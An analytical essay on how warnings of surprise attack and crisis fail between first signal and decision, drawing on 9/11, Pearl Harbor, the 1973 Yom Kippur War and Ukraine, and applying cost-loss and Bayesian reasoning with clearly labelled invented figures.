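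The 9/11 Commission is cautious about whether a stronger response would have stopped the plot. It thinks that prompt action on the Phoenix memo alone would not have done so, although such action might have made headquarters take Moussaoui more seriously. The agent who wrote the memo was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. Following Moussaoui's connections to Germany would have required fast cooperation from the German government. The best chance was probably with Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were using their real names, and Hazmi had been listed in the San Diego telephone directory. The Commission believes that investigators could have held both men on immigration charges or as witnesses in the Cole case, and that this might have derailed the plan, but that finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill.

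Publicity might have worked better than a quiet search. The 9/11 Commission thought the most likely way to find the two men was a police lookout notice combined with a media campaign, which might have disrupted the plot even if nobody caught them. Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the plotters, told interrogators that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed would have called off the attacks if he had known of Moussaoui's arrest, though this is one prisoner's claim about what another man would have done. The FBI would have considered a public search only if it had thought an attack was imminent, and nobody there believed these two men were about to take part in one.

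The general warning could have supported tactical warning here, as Davis says it should. A headquarters that seriously expected a hijacking at home might have treated Moussaoui as urgent. But the 9/11 Commission found that nobody handling the late leads connected them to the summer's threat reports. Analysts at the Counterterrorist Center had not worked out how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, so they had no list of indicators for such an attack. Flight training by suspected extremists would have been an obvious entry. The Commission says that the methods developed since Pearl Harbor for detecting surprise attacks did not fail but were "not really tried" against al-Qaeda, except in analyzing its work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

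The leads are much easier to see now because we know which men hijacked the aircraft. Officials at the time had to pick them out from a mass of other reports. Clarke told the Commission that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings. The July reports that Bin Ladin had postponed his attack by up to two months now seem almost to have predicted the date, but officials could not have known then that they were any more reliable than the earlier reports of an attack in early July. Clarke also conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it immediately.

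People made some of the criticism before the attacks, so it does not depend on hindsight. The Phoenix agent asked for checks on flying schools two months before the attacks. A supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the agent there replied that this was not going to happen. On 29 August an FBI agent investigating the Cole bombing learned that he could not join the search for Mihdhar, because a colleague had misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. He wrote back that "someday someone will die", and that the public would not understand why the FBI had not used every resource it had.

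## Where a warning can fail between first signal and decision

In the summer of 2001, the Phoenix memo did not reach managers at FBI headquarters in time. The briefing item of 6 August reached the president but led to no meeting. Intelligence scholars compare such cases by dividing the path from an enemy's action to a government's response into steps.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), written for the US Army War College, describes four stages of warning used by the strategist Thomas Mahnken. First, an enemy does something, and intelligence services either observe it or miss it. Second, analysts interpret what the services collected, correctly or not. Third, the analysts present their interpretation to decision-makers, who choose whether to act. Fourth, those who decide to act may take the right measure, the wrong one, or end up doing nothing.

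Mahnken's third step has several parts, and each can fail separately. Someone has to send the warning, an official has to receive and believe it, and a person with authority has to choose a response. Most arguments about who was to blame for a disaster are about this step.

### Observation and interpretation

The first two steps often fail together, because analysts look for the signs their beliefs lead them to expect. In 1973 Israeli intelligence relied on an informal checklist called "the Concept". According to Copple, analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign, because Egyptian doctrine called for one at the start of a war.

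The Egyptians had judged Israel's air defences too strong and planned to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces instead. They had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts had grown used to seeing troops there. About a week before the attack, Egypt called up reservists, apparently for that year's exercise, and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had plenty of information, but its analysts had a harmless explanation for nearly all of it.

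Japan deceived American analysts before Pearl Harbor. The fleet sailing towards Hawaii kept radio silence while stations on land sent false messages. Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, took the silence to mean that the aircraft carriers were still in home waters.

### Getting the warning across

Secrecy can stop a warning before it reaches the people who need it. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy sent a war warning that Japanese forces seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, the navy and army commanders in Hawaii, had orders to tell as few people as possible in order to protect the intelligence sources. Short knew about the message, but the navy did not share it with his intelligence staff. The navy also did not tell them it had discovered that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign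 that a country expects to abandon its embassies within days. Copple believes this information would have shown the army that sabotage on the island was not Japan's most likely move.

Officials who receive a warning may not know how to interpret it. American analysts attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgements, but Copple says that people elsewhere in national security often do not understand the difference between moderate and high. She attended a planning session at which US officers tried to define "unambiguous warning", a clear sign that war is about to begin. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. Officers who define the term differently might start a plan that begins "on unambiguous warning" on different days.

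Experts may also word their warnings too weakly. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, found that many warnings of war and mass killing were vague or hedged. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) advises experts to say how likely an event is, when it might happen and how bad it could be. He quotes a British scientist, Jonathan Ball, who wondered whether he and his colleagues should have gone on the BBC early in the COVID-19 outbreak to say that hundreds of thousands of people would die. At the time, none of them had thought this would be constructive. According to Meyer, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse was satisfied to be "heard and understood". Intelligence analysts who try to stay out of policy are also likely to stop once they have been understood.

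### Why officials do not believe a warning

Officials have fixed beliefs about adversaries too. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Washington declassified an unusual amount of what it knew. Copple writes that the invasion still caught Germany and France off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. More detail about Russian troops might not have helped much. It would have shown what the army could do, but the Germans and French doubted that Putin intended to invade, and troops on a border could be a bluff.

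A belief can also come from an earlier crisis. Meyer suggests that European officials underestimated the coronavirus partly because they had planned for influenza and many remembered critics accusing Britain of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. Leaders in many Asian countries had planned for more dangerous viruses. Remembering an earlier crisis can sometimes help, as in 2001, when the recent war in Kosovo encouraged governments to act to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia.

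Officials may also discount a warning because they distrust its source. Meyer argues that scientists mainly ask how good the evidence is, while officials learn to ask who benefits from a claim, since many of the warnings they receive come with a request for money. He cites a New York Times investigation that found some in the US government discounted early coronavirus warnings because they thought the people giving them were biased about China.

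A source can lose trust by being wrong once. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Egyptian attack was more likely than it did in October. No attack came in May. Betts (1978) reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, an article on why intelligence fails, that David Elazar, the chief of staff, then complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he could not persuade his colleagues.

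Officials also have too much to read. Betts recalls that even as a junior staff member of the National Security Council he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his job. A president has far more subjects and less time for each. Meyer points out that experts and officials therefore experience the same warning differently. An expert follows one subject and rarely sees a serious warning, while an official constantly receives them from many sources. Some warners try to stand out by using an unusual channel, which presumably works only while few people do it. Ambassadors, for example, have sent a formal diplomatic note instead of a routine report. In 2004 Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, risked his career by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio.

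### Choosing a response and carrying it out

An official who believes a warning must still find a way to act on it, and the obvious measure may be politically impossible. Responsible Statecraft's *How crisis warning works*, an article from the early months of the pandemic, gives the example of Afghanistan. Before September 2001, US intelligence knew al-Qaeda's aims, Bin Ladin's whereabouts in the country and his relationship with the Taliban. The United States could in principle have invaded then, but no administration could have won enough support at home or abroad for a war based on a warning. The first President Bush had struggled to gather support for driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990, even though Iraq had already invaded. This is a convincing defence of the decision not to invade Afghanistan, but it does not cover smaller measures, such as telling FBI field offices to look for plots,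 which needed no public support.

If officials expect a measure to be unpopular, they may never examine it. According to a Reuters account that Meyer cites, lockdowns like those in China and Italy at first seemed inconceivable in Britain, so officials did not consider them in depth. Experts lose credibility if they propose something that seems unthinkable, but if they propose only what seems feasible, officials may not learn that they have other options. Meyer thinks a model from Imperial College London had so much influence partly because it estimated deaths under several policies.

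A warning can also do economic damage. In January 2022 Ukrainian officials feared that American predictions of an invasion would cause panic and drive businesses out of the country. President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters in Kyiv that people abroad had the mistaken impression that a war was under way.

An essay in The Cipher Brief by a veteran of nearly three decades in US intelligence adds a personal motive for waiting. Officials who act on a warning that proves wrong visibly lose political capital or gain a reputation for crying wolf. If they ignore a warning that proves right, they share the blame with colleagues and predecessors. Individuals are sometimes held responsible, as when Kimmel and Short both lost their commands within two weeks of Pearl Harbor. But the essay is probably right about general warnings, because dozens of officials may hear one over several years, and it is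 hard to say which of them should have acted, or when.

The essay's most useful observation is that an analyst's job ends with the warning, and usually no single office has the authority to turn that warning into a policymaker's decision. The domestic agencies in 2001 are a good example, since they had no plan and no one directing them. The essay recommends making one person responsible for converting warnings into action and judging that person's performance on it.

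The former officer cites a corporate intelligence team that forecast the start of the Ukraine war to within 24 hours as evidence that organisations can do better. The company moved its people before the invasion, whereas governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and greatly increased their supply of weapons only afterwards. The comparison comes from the person who led the team, and it is not entirely fair. The company needed only to get its own staff out of danger, which it could do alone and at modest cost, while governments were trying to stop a war, or at least to prepare another country for one. The governments' warning was also about as specific as such warnings get, with a likely period and plausible scenarios, so a lack of detail cannot explain what they left undone.

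The last step, carrying out the response, depends largely on having enough time. Israel's defence plan assumed that Egyptian preparations would give 48 hours' clear notice, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. According to Copple, senior officers realised only on 5 October 1973 that what they had taken for an Egyptian exercise was not one, and Israel began a partial call-up the next morning, the day of the attack. Knowing the exact date two days ahead would have helped greatly at this step.

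### Betts on why failures are inevitable

Betts concluded in 1978 that no reorganisation could prevent intelligence failures. He attributed major warning failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, and less often to analysts who missed important data. He argued that certainty is impossible because the evidence is ambiguous, the people judging it are ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster gradually decay.

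Betts also objected to treating analysis and decision as successive steps, because each affects the other. What officials already want to do influences what they ask analysts and which answers they take seriously. Elazar's case is a small example, because the outcome of one warning changed how his colleagues heard the next. Betts thought intelligence failure was inseparable from policy failure. If he is right, failures often will not fit neatly into either Type A, which belong to the intelligence service, or Type B, which belong to officials.

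Two cases in his notes show why he distrusted simple remedies. A US Senate committee deplored officials' habit of reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, which had contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973, however, people disregarded signs of war because analysts had concluded in their finished reports that war was unlikely. An instruction to trust the analysts would have helped in the Cyprus crisis but done harm in Israel.

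Israel's proposed reforms after the 1973 war included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central evaluation unit. Betts also pointed out that the United States already had, or had recently had, an equivalent of each, and its agencies still failed to foresee the war.

Betts considered six common proposals for reducing intelligence failures: worst-case analysis, letting several advocates argue before the decision-maker, appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies, rewarding or punishing analysts, and training people to think better. He judged that leaders lacked the time for some, and that the others created new problems while solving old ones. For instance, he noted that non-expert leaders have difficulty choosing between experts who disagree, so hearing more advocates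 can strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones.

By "inevitable", Betts means that failures cannot be eliminated, though reforms could still make them rarer. Copple observes that Israel's commission of inquiry called for more dissent within intelligence analysis after 1973, and that the same faults reappeared before October 2023. That is consistent with Betts's idea that reforms decay, but it doesn't prove that the reforms did nothing, because nobody knows how many surprises Israel avoided in the fifty years between.

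Writers on preventing wars encountered a similar problem. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation, George and Holl (1997) observed that specialists disagreed about what preventive diplomacy included, but all agreed that it had no chance without early warning. Scholars of conflict prevention still cite George and Holl on the gap between warning and response. Many people who built forecasting systems seem to have assumed that early warning was also sufficient, expecting more accurate forecasts to bring prompt action. The forecasts improved considerably, but their makers still complain that officials do not use them.

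In *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy look for a way to recognise the people worth listening to. Clarke is the former counterterrorism coordinator whose own warnings went largely unanswered in 2001. He and Eddy collected cases of people who predicted disasters, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the rise of ISIS, and whom those in charge ignored. They examine four factors: the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning, and the critics who reject it. The critics are a useful addition to Mahnken's chain, which omits rival experts even though an official often hears a warning and its rebuttal on the same day. But Clarke and Eddy started from predictions that came true, and learning which features mark a good warning would also require studying confident, well-qualified people who predicted disasters that never happened.

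### Were the warnings as good as they look?

Meyer had similar doubts about the whole literature. He noticed that after disasters, people often said those in power had disregarded excellent early warnings. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 was one of the most striking examples. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that he wondered why everyone would ignore warnings that were so plentiful, timely and good. He thought scholars might be exaggerating the quality of the warnings and underestimating how hard it was for officials to know whom to believe. He assembled a team to find out, with a grant from the European Research Council.

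*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), which won the International Studies Association's award for the best book of the year, compares three countries (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three organisations (the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). It examines in depth the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Most earlier work had dealt with either intelligence services or campaigners, but this book covers both. It compares the warnings of analysts and diplomats inside government with those of journalists and non-governmental organisations outside it.

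The chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade and distinguishes three kinds of claim that it may contain. A diplomat who reports that a militia is arming makes a knowledge claim. She makes a relevance claim if she adds that refugees will soon reach her own country's borders, and an action claim if she proposes sending peacekeepers. An official can accept one claim and reject another. He may believe that a massacre is coming but think that it does not concern his government, or that peacekeepers would make things worse.

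*Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), the book's opening chapter, assesses a warning by whether it led officials to pay more attention, change their attitudes or mobilise for action. By that measure, a warning can have an effect even if the war goes ahead. A researcher who counted only successful prevention would not distinguish a warning that convinced a whole cabinet but failed to prevent war from one that nobody read.

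The team explains differences in persuasiveness by the nature of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person warning and the person warned. According to Meyer's 2020 article, the most effective warners had a good professional record, had already gained decision-makers' trust through personal contact, and knew what decision-makers cared about. They also tended to share decision-makers' broad political outlook and to accept some risk to their careers. One of the most successful warnings the team found described the humanitarian suffering, but also explained how the conflict would matter to voters at home, such as evangelical Christians, and might damage the government's electoral chances.

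Meyer concludes that writers tend to overestimate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone. Hindsight is part of the problem, because once people know that a genocide took place, a sentence in an old report that mentioned the risk of violence looks like a clear warning of genocide. The team's book has a chapter on this problem in the case of Rwanda. Erik Dahl, an intelligence scholar at the US Naval Postgraduate School, drew from the book the lesson that warnings are rarely as clear or as numerous at the time as they later seem.

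The literature on military surprise is similarly unclear about what the warnings were. Copple, relying on a study by three other writers, says that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, but that leaders did not recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. Grabo, who worked in warning from its early years, wrote that the North Korean invasion largely surprised the agencies. The two accounts give opposite answers on whether officials ignored a good warning about Korea, though they may describe different events, since China entered the war later in 1950.

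The book has limits as evidence. All four conflicts took place, so the team could compare persuasive warnings with unpersuasive ones, but could not show how often equally persuasive warnings turn out to be wrong. All four were also foreign wars for the American, British and German officials, and an official may need less persuading when the expected victims are his own citizens. The list of traits is also worrying, because if officials listen mainly to people they know and agree with, a warning's success depends partly on things unrelated to whether it is true.

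Meyer accepts that the main explanation may be that leaders cannot tolerate uncomfortable advice, and he recommends being sceptical of any excuse for not having noticed a warning. Some leaders also punish people for speaking up. In 2020 Captain Brett Crozier lost command of the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* after sending an outspoken message about the virus on board to too many people.

### When is it reasonable to ignore a warning?

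Dismissing every warning of war can be the most accurate policy and still be a terrible one if nobody takes precautions against the rare year in which it fails. Betts repeats a story about a man said to have worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. The man recalled that worried colleagues predicted war every year, and that he told them each time there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in about 45 years out of 47, but his two errors were presumably the two world wars.

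A later disaster does not settle whether an official was wrong to doubt a warning, because that depends on what he could have known at the time. In October 1973, Elazar's colleagues had some reason to prefer the intelligence officers' judgement to his, because those officers had correctly forecast in May that there would be no war. One correct forecast of peace is little evidence that an analyst would recognise the approach of war, but relying on it was not stupid, and his colleagues had no long record to go on.

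How hard it would have been to find out more also matters. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty, Kermit Tyler, told them to disregard it because he thought the aircraft were American bombers arriving from the mainland. According to Copple, he did not radio the aircraft to check. His explanation was plausible, and given how few people Kimmel and Short were allowed to tell, he may well not have known that the navy expected a Japanese attack somewhere. His mistake is therefore fairly easy to forgive. The people who restricted the war warning are harder to excuse, because they left the officers who received the last signals without the information that would have made those signals alarming.

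Kimmel and Short had received the general warning. Copple thinks the signals gave them ample warning, and that they could have acted but waited for more certainty. That may be too confident, because naval analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to strike British Malaya, and the message of 27 November did not name Hawaii as a likely target. But the case against the two commanders rests partly on what the navy had foreseen before the attack. In US war games, the officers playing Japan had begun by attacking Pearl Harbor from aircraft carriers. In December 1940 Claude Bloch, the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii, had told the navy's leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. The commanders could reasonably have doubted that the attack would come in Hawaii that week, but it is much harder to defend leaving the base unready for an attack that American officers had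 already rehearsed.

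## When acting on an uncertain warning is worth the cost

Some precautions are easy enough to be worth taking even when an attack is unlikely. Grabo thinks that if analysts had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10% in early December 1941, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a rule called the cost-loss model to decide whether a precaution is worth its price. The paper *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. Suppose a road authority expects to lose L if ice forms on untreated roads, and can prevent the loss by spending C on grit. If the chance of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The authority should treat the roads when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. If the grit costs a tenth of the loss, as the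 precaution does in an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, the authority should treat the roads whenever the chance of ice is above 10%.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to chase off a wolf, at a total cost of $60. The wolf might otherwise eat three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the shepherd boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his calls could then be false alarms.

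The standard model assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Guards and checkpoints rarely do, so a security decision needs another term, e, for the share of the risk that a measure removes. A government should then act when

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance of an attack in the period the measure covers, L is the loss from an attack and C is the cost of the measure. The term e has to allow for attackers who change their plans. If guards at one station merely send the bombers to another, e is close to zero, however safe the first station becomes.

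The numbers in the next three cases are invented. Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion, and a general warning implies a 2% chance of one each month. A nationwide alert, with extra police at stations, airports and public buildings, costs $500 million a month and removes 30% of the risk. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $60 million a month, so the government would spend more than eight times what it expected to save.

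Suppose a tactical warning puts the chance of an attack on one site at 20%, and an attack would cause $10 billion in losses. Guarding the site costs $5 million and removes 80% of the risk. The expected benefit is $1.6 billion, or 320 times the cost.

Officials could also respond to the general warning with a lasting safeguard, such as stronger doors or better checks on explosives. At 2% a month, the chance of at least one attack over a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves that risk therefore has an expected benefit of nearly $1.1 billion a year.

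| Measure (invented figures) | Chance of attack in the period | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit | Cost | Chance at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide alert, one month | 2% | 0.3 | $60 million | $500 million | 16.7% |
| One-site alert | 20% | 0.8 | $1.6 billion | $5 million | 0.06% |
| Lasting safeguard, one year | 21.5% | 0.5 | $1.1 billion | $100 million | 2% |

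A vague warning can justify inexpensive, lasting safeguards even when it does not justify a nationwide alert. An official with good reason to refuse an alert may therefore still lack a good reason to do nothing. For example, the order that FBI field offices never received in 2001 would have cost very little.

The one-site alert does so well partly because an attack is more likely, but mostly because the alert's detail makes the response cheap. Even if the chance of an attack were only 2%, guarding the site would cost $5 million and have an expected benefit of $160 million.

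A vague warning also makes it hard to know e for a lasting safeguard, because a government that doesn't know the method of attack may buy the wrong protection. Stronger cockpit doors, for example, do nothing against a truck bomb. If the safeguard in the example removed 5% of the risk instead of half, its benefit would fall to about $108 million a year, and it would barely pay for itself. The argument for lasting measures is therefore strongest when they help against many kinds of attack.

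Some countries can't rely on basic precautions alone. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), a study by an Israeli colonel at the US National Defense University, distinguishes the basic precautions a state always maintains from the emergency measures it adds on strategic warning. Israel's army consisted mainly of reservists, and its basic preparedness was normally far below what it needed to face a massive attack. Chorev blames Israel's unreadiness in October 1973 more on missing emergency measures than on missing basic ones. Such a country sometimes has to decide whether to pay for an alert.

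### Why most alarms are false

The decision depends on how far officials should trust an alarm. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, if they know how often the warning system errs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack occurs in 1% of months. The system raises an alarm in 90% of the months with an attack, but also in 5% of the months without one.

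Over 1,000 months there would be 10 attacks, and the system would detect nine of them. In the other 990 months it would raise about 50 false alarms. Only nine of roughly 59 alarms would be right, or about 15%. Written as a formula, the chance of an attack given an alarm is

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The system in this example is quite accurate, but most of its alarms are false because attacks are rare. Even a small error rate across the many quiet months produces more alarms than the few attacks do. An alarm still raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 15%, while a month without one lowers it to about 0.1%.

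When the chance of an attack after an alarm is 15%, guarding a single threatened site is clearly worthwhile. The nationwide alert falls just short, since it costs $500 million and has an expected benefit of about $460 million. If the system detected every attack, the chance would rise only to about 17%, and the alert would just pay for itself. Halving the false alarms instead would raise the chance to 27%, which would comfortably justify the alert. When attacks are rare, then, a service that wants officials to act on its alarms may gain more by reducing false alarms than by detecting the last few plots it misses, although missed plots also do damage.

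Grabo recommends Bayes' rule to analysts because it makes them judge separately how strongly each report points to one course of action, which helps them not to ignore evidence they dislike. Egyptian troops near the Suez Canal in autumn 1973 were weak evidence of war because they came every year. On the evening of 4 October, however, Israeli intelligence learned that Soviet aircraft were coming to collect the families of Soviet officials from Egypt and Syria. Israeli commanders could find no adequate explanation for this, so it should have raised their estimate of the likelihood of war much more than the troops did.

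### Crying wolf

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms. They give up too soon, because even a useful warning system normally produces short runs of false alarms. If each alarm has a 15% chance of being right and the alarms are independent, three in a row will all be false about 61% of the time, and ten in a row about 20% of the time.

Real officials often behave like the villagers, and even correct warnings can discredit the people who give them. Grabo gives the example of Hitler's attack on Western Europe, which he postponed repeatedly in the early months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy to the head of German military intelligence, who was an informant for the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. His warnings were valid when he gave them, but the attack kept being postponed,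 and neither the French nor the Dutch had put their forces on alert when it came on 10 May 1940.

A service might try to protect its credibility by warning only when it is fairly sure. Roulston and Smith modeled when this would help, assuming that people are less likely to obey a warning if many earlier ones were false. In the simplest version, where precautions cost very little and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best policy is to warn only when the chance of the event is above about 58%. If everyone obeyed, the service should warn at almost any probability. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect obedience might justify this threshold, which otherwise seems much too high.

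This applies poorly to terrorism or surprise attack. When the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the model's best threshold reduces the total expected cost by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and the service is almost never near certain. An intelligence service that keeps quiet until it is sure would gain a little trust but lose most of its chances to help. The result depends on an assumed relationship between false alarms and obedience, which Roulston and Smith admit is poorly understood, but the reasoning seems sound.

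They would prefer forecasters to state the probability and let users compare it with their own costs. A service that gives only a yes or no decides, without saying so, how much a false alarm matters to its users. Stating the probability suits intelligence analysts who want to stay out of policy, provided that officials can use it.

### Israel in May and October 1973

Some warnings look like false alarms because the response to them deterred the enemy. Afterwards, it is very hard to tell whether the response was necessary. The intelligence scholar Michael Handel called such a warning a self-negating prophecy. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) included it among the paradoxes that summed up his pessimism about preventing surprise attacks.

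The usual example is the alarm of May 1973, when reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-month to regain the Sinai Peninsula. According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a repost of a Times of Israel article, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war in a redeployment known as Blue-White. Israel also called up some reservists, at great expense. Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that the Arab states knew they were not ready to fight. The Egyptian army soon stood down. Insiders praised Zeira for staying calm, and Dayan and Elazar were reluctant to challenge him after that.

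Many people in Israel and elsewhere have assumed that the mobilisation deterred an attack. If so, the warning was correct, the response worked, and Zeira got the credit for having opposed it. But there are at least two other accounts. According to QOSHE's article, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did intend to attack in May but postponed it because his Syrian ally, Hafez Assad, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. In that case, the warning was correct, but the costly response made no difference.

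*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (*Intelligence and National Security*, 2013) rejects this whole account. It uses minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring and had called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The minutes are better evidence than later memoirs of what Israeli leaders thought at the time, although they can't establish what Sadat intended. If the article is right, May 1973 is a poor example of Handel's paradox, because nobody heeded a warning of immediate attack. But historians still disagree even with the minutes open, which supports his point about how hard such cases are to judge in retrospect.

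The article also describes a better outcome of the May discussions than most accounts do. The government told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, almost exactly when it came. The army had this strategic warning but ignored the directive in late September and early October.

By then Israel had received many warnings, including 11 from foreign intelligence sources in September alone, according to QOSHE's article. King Hussein of Jordan flew in on 25 September to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Zeira still thought war very unlikely.

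On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, even though Zeira rated the danger as extremely low. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, a 2019 article by Shmuel Even for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, regards his decisions as a clear attempt at risk management. Under the cost-loss rule, a small p could justify these measures because they were cheap. The extra tanks probably kept Syria from capturing the Golan Heights.

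Calling up the reserves was far more expensive, and on 5 October nobody ordered it. A low estimate of p was only part of the reason. Even writes that Elazar and Dayan also misjudged how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until the reserves arrived. Chorev similarly attributes the delay largely to confidence that Israel could absorb an attack without excessive losses. Elazar and Dayan therefore underestimated L as well. A correct estimate of p would not have been enough to change the decision if they believed a day's delay would do little harm.

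Israel's partial mobilisation in May 1973 was expensive, but much less damaging than its late mobilisation in October. Israel did not receive a firm warning until four in the morning on 6 October, ten hours before the attack, and general mobilisation began about five hours later, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. The first reservists were just arriving at their bases when the war began. In the Sinai, about 18,000 Israeli troops faced an Egyptian assault force of more than 100,000. Three days later, Israel had lost considerable ground on both fronts, according to UPI's *Dayan opposed Yom Kippur call-up* (2013). Its forces then recovered and counterattacked.

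Handel concluded that a vulnerable country should always mobilise when in doubt, even at very high cost. He added that it must take care not to let frequent mobilisation make it less alert, and should draw up detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. He also wanted armies to plan on having no warning at all. His advice to mobilise makes sense if the alternative might be national defeat, but "when in doubt" is a very low threshold. A government that followed it literally would call up its reserves most years and would have to work hard to stay alert.

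### What the rule leaves out

To apply the rule, officials need a probability that they hardly ever have. They can partly avoid this problem by calculating the probability at which a measure breaks even and judging only whether the real probability is higher. In the invented cases, an official who can't say whether the monthly risk is 1% or 5% can still buy the safeguard and refuse the nationwide alert, because neither decision changes within that range. He needs a better estimate only if the break-even point falls inside the range he considers plausible. Many governments also have graded alert levels, which let them take inexpensive measures before committing to expensive ones.

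Unlike the weather, an enemy can exploit the defender's estimate. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, discusses another of Handel's paradoxes, that an attack can become less risky because it looks too risky to attempt. The defender dismisses signs of it as absurd and so is unprepared. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a Hamas plan for a large attack at least a year before October 2023, but officers thought it beyond the group's abilities. They were imagining an attack on an alert army, and the army apparently had no plan for a surprise on that scale. If officials treat p as zero, the rule will never justify any precaution, however large the possible loss.

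An expected-value calculation also counts a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for a rich government facing many moderate risks, since its good and bad luck will roughly even out, but less so when a country might never recover from the loss. Chorev observes that the Arab states could lose a war and still exist, while Israel had little territory to retreat into. Grabo makes a similar exception for dangers so disastrous that even a low probability calls for action, and gives the example of tenuous evidence that terrorists have a nuclear weapon in an American city. She also says that an intelligence service that always presents the worst case will lose its credibility, so the exception has to remain rare.

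A military alert can provoke a war. Grabo warns that mobilising may deter an undecided enemy or provoke him to strike first, and *Interlude Complacent Alert*, a book chapter on the Israeli army in 1973, lists fear of escalation among the reasons for the limited response. The cost of an alert should include this risk. If an alert made a $10 billion war one percentage point more likely, its expected cost would rise by $100 million.

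Officials who are unsure often wait, which may be sensible. Suppose the chance of attack is 10%, the loss is again $10 billion, and a mobilisation costs $500 million and would prevent 60% of the loss if ordered today. Ordering it today has an expected net gain of $100 million. If officials could learn for certain by tomorrow whether the attack was coming, they would pay for mobilisation only if they needed it. Even if the delay meant that mobilising prevented only 30% of the loss, waiting would have an expected net gain of $250 million. But if mobilising tomorrow would prevent only 10% of the loss, the expected net gain from waiting would fall to $50 million, and acting today would be better.

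The calculation works only if officials become certain when they expect to, and Grabo's view of late reports gives little reason to think they will. Israel received a clear warning in October 1973, but too late for mobilisation to achieve most of what it could have achieved two days earlier.

The consequences may also be very different for the officials who decide than for the public. Even on the morning of the attack, Dayan argued against a full call-up because he feared a political backlash, according to documents that UPI describes. It was the holiest day of the Jewish year, a few weeks before an election. He and Meir also rejected Elazar's proposal for a pre-emptive air strike, mainly because they feared losing American support, which was a legitimate national concern. Fear of a political backlash is harder to defend, although an official doesn't have to be unusually selfish to feel it.

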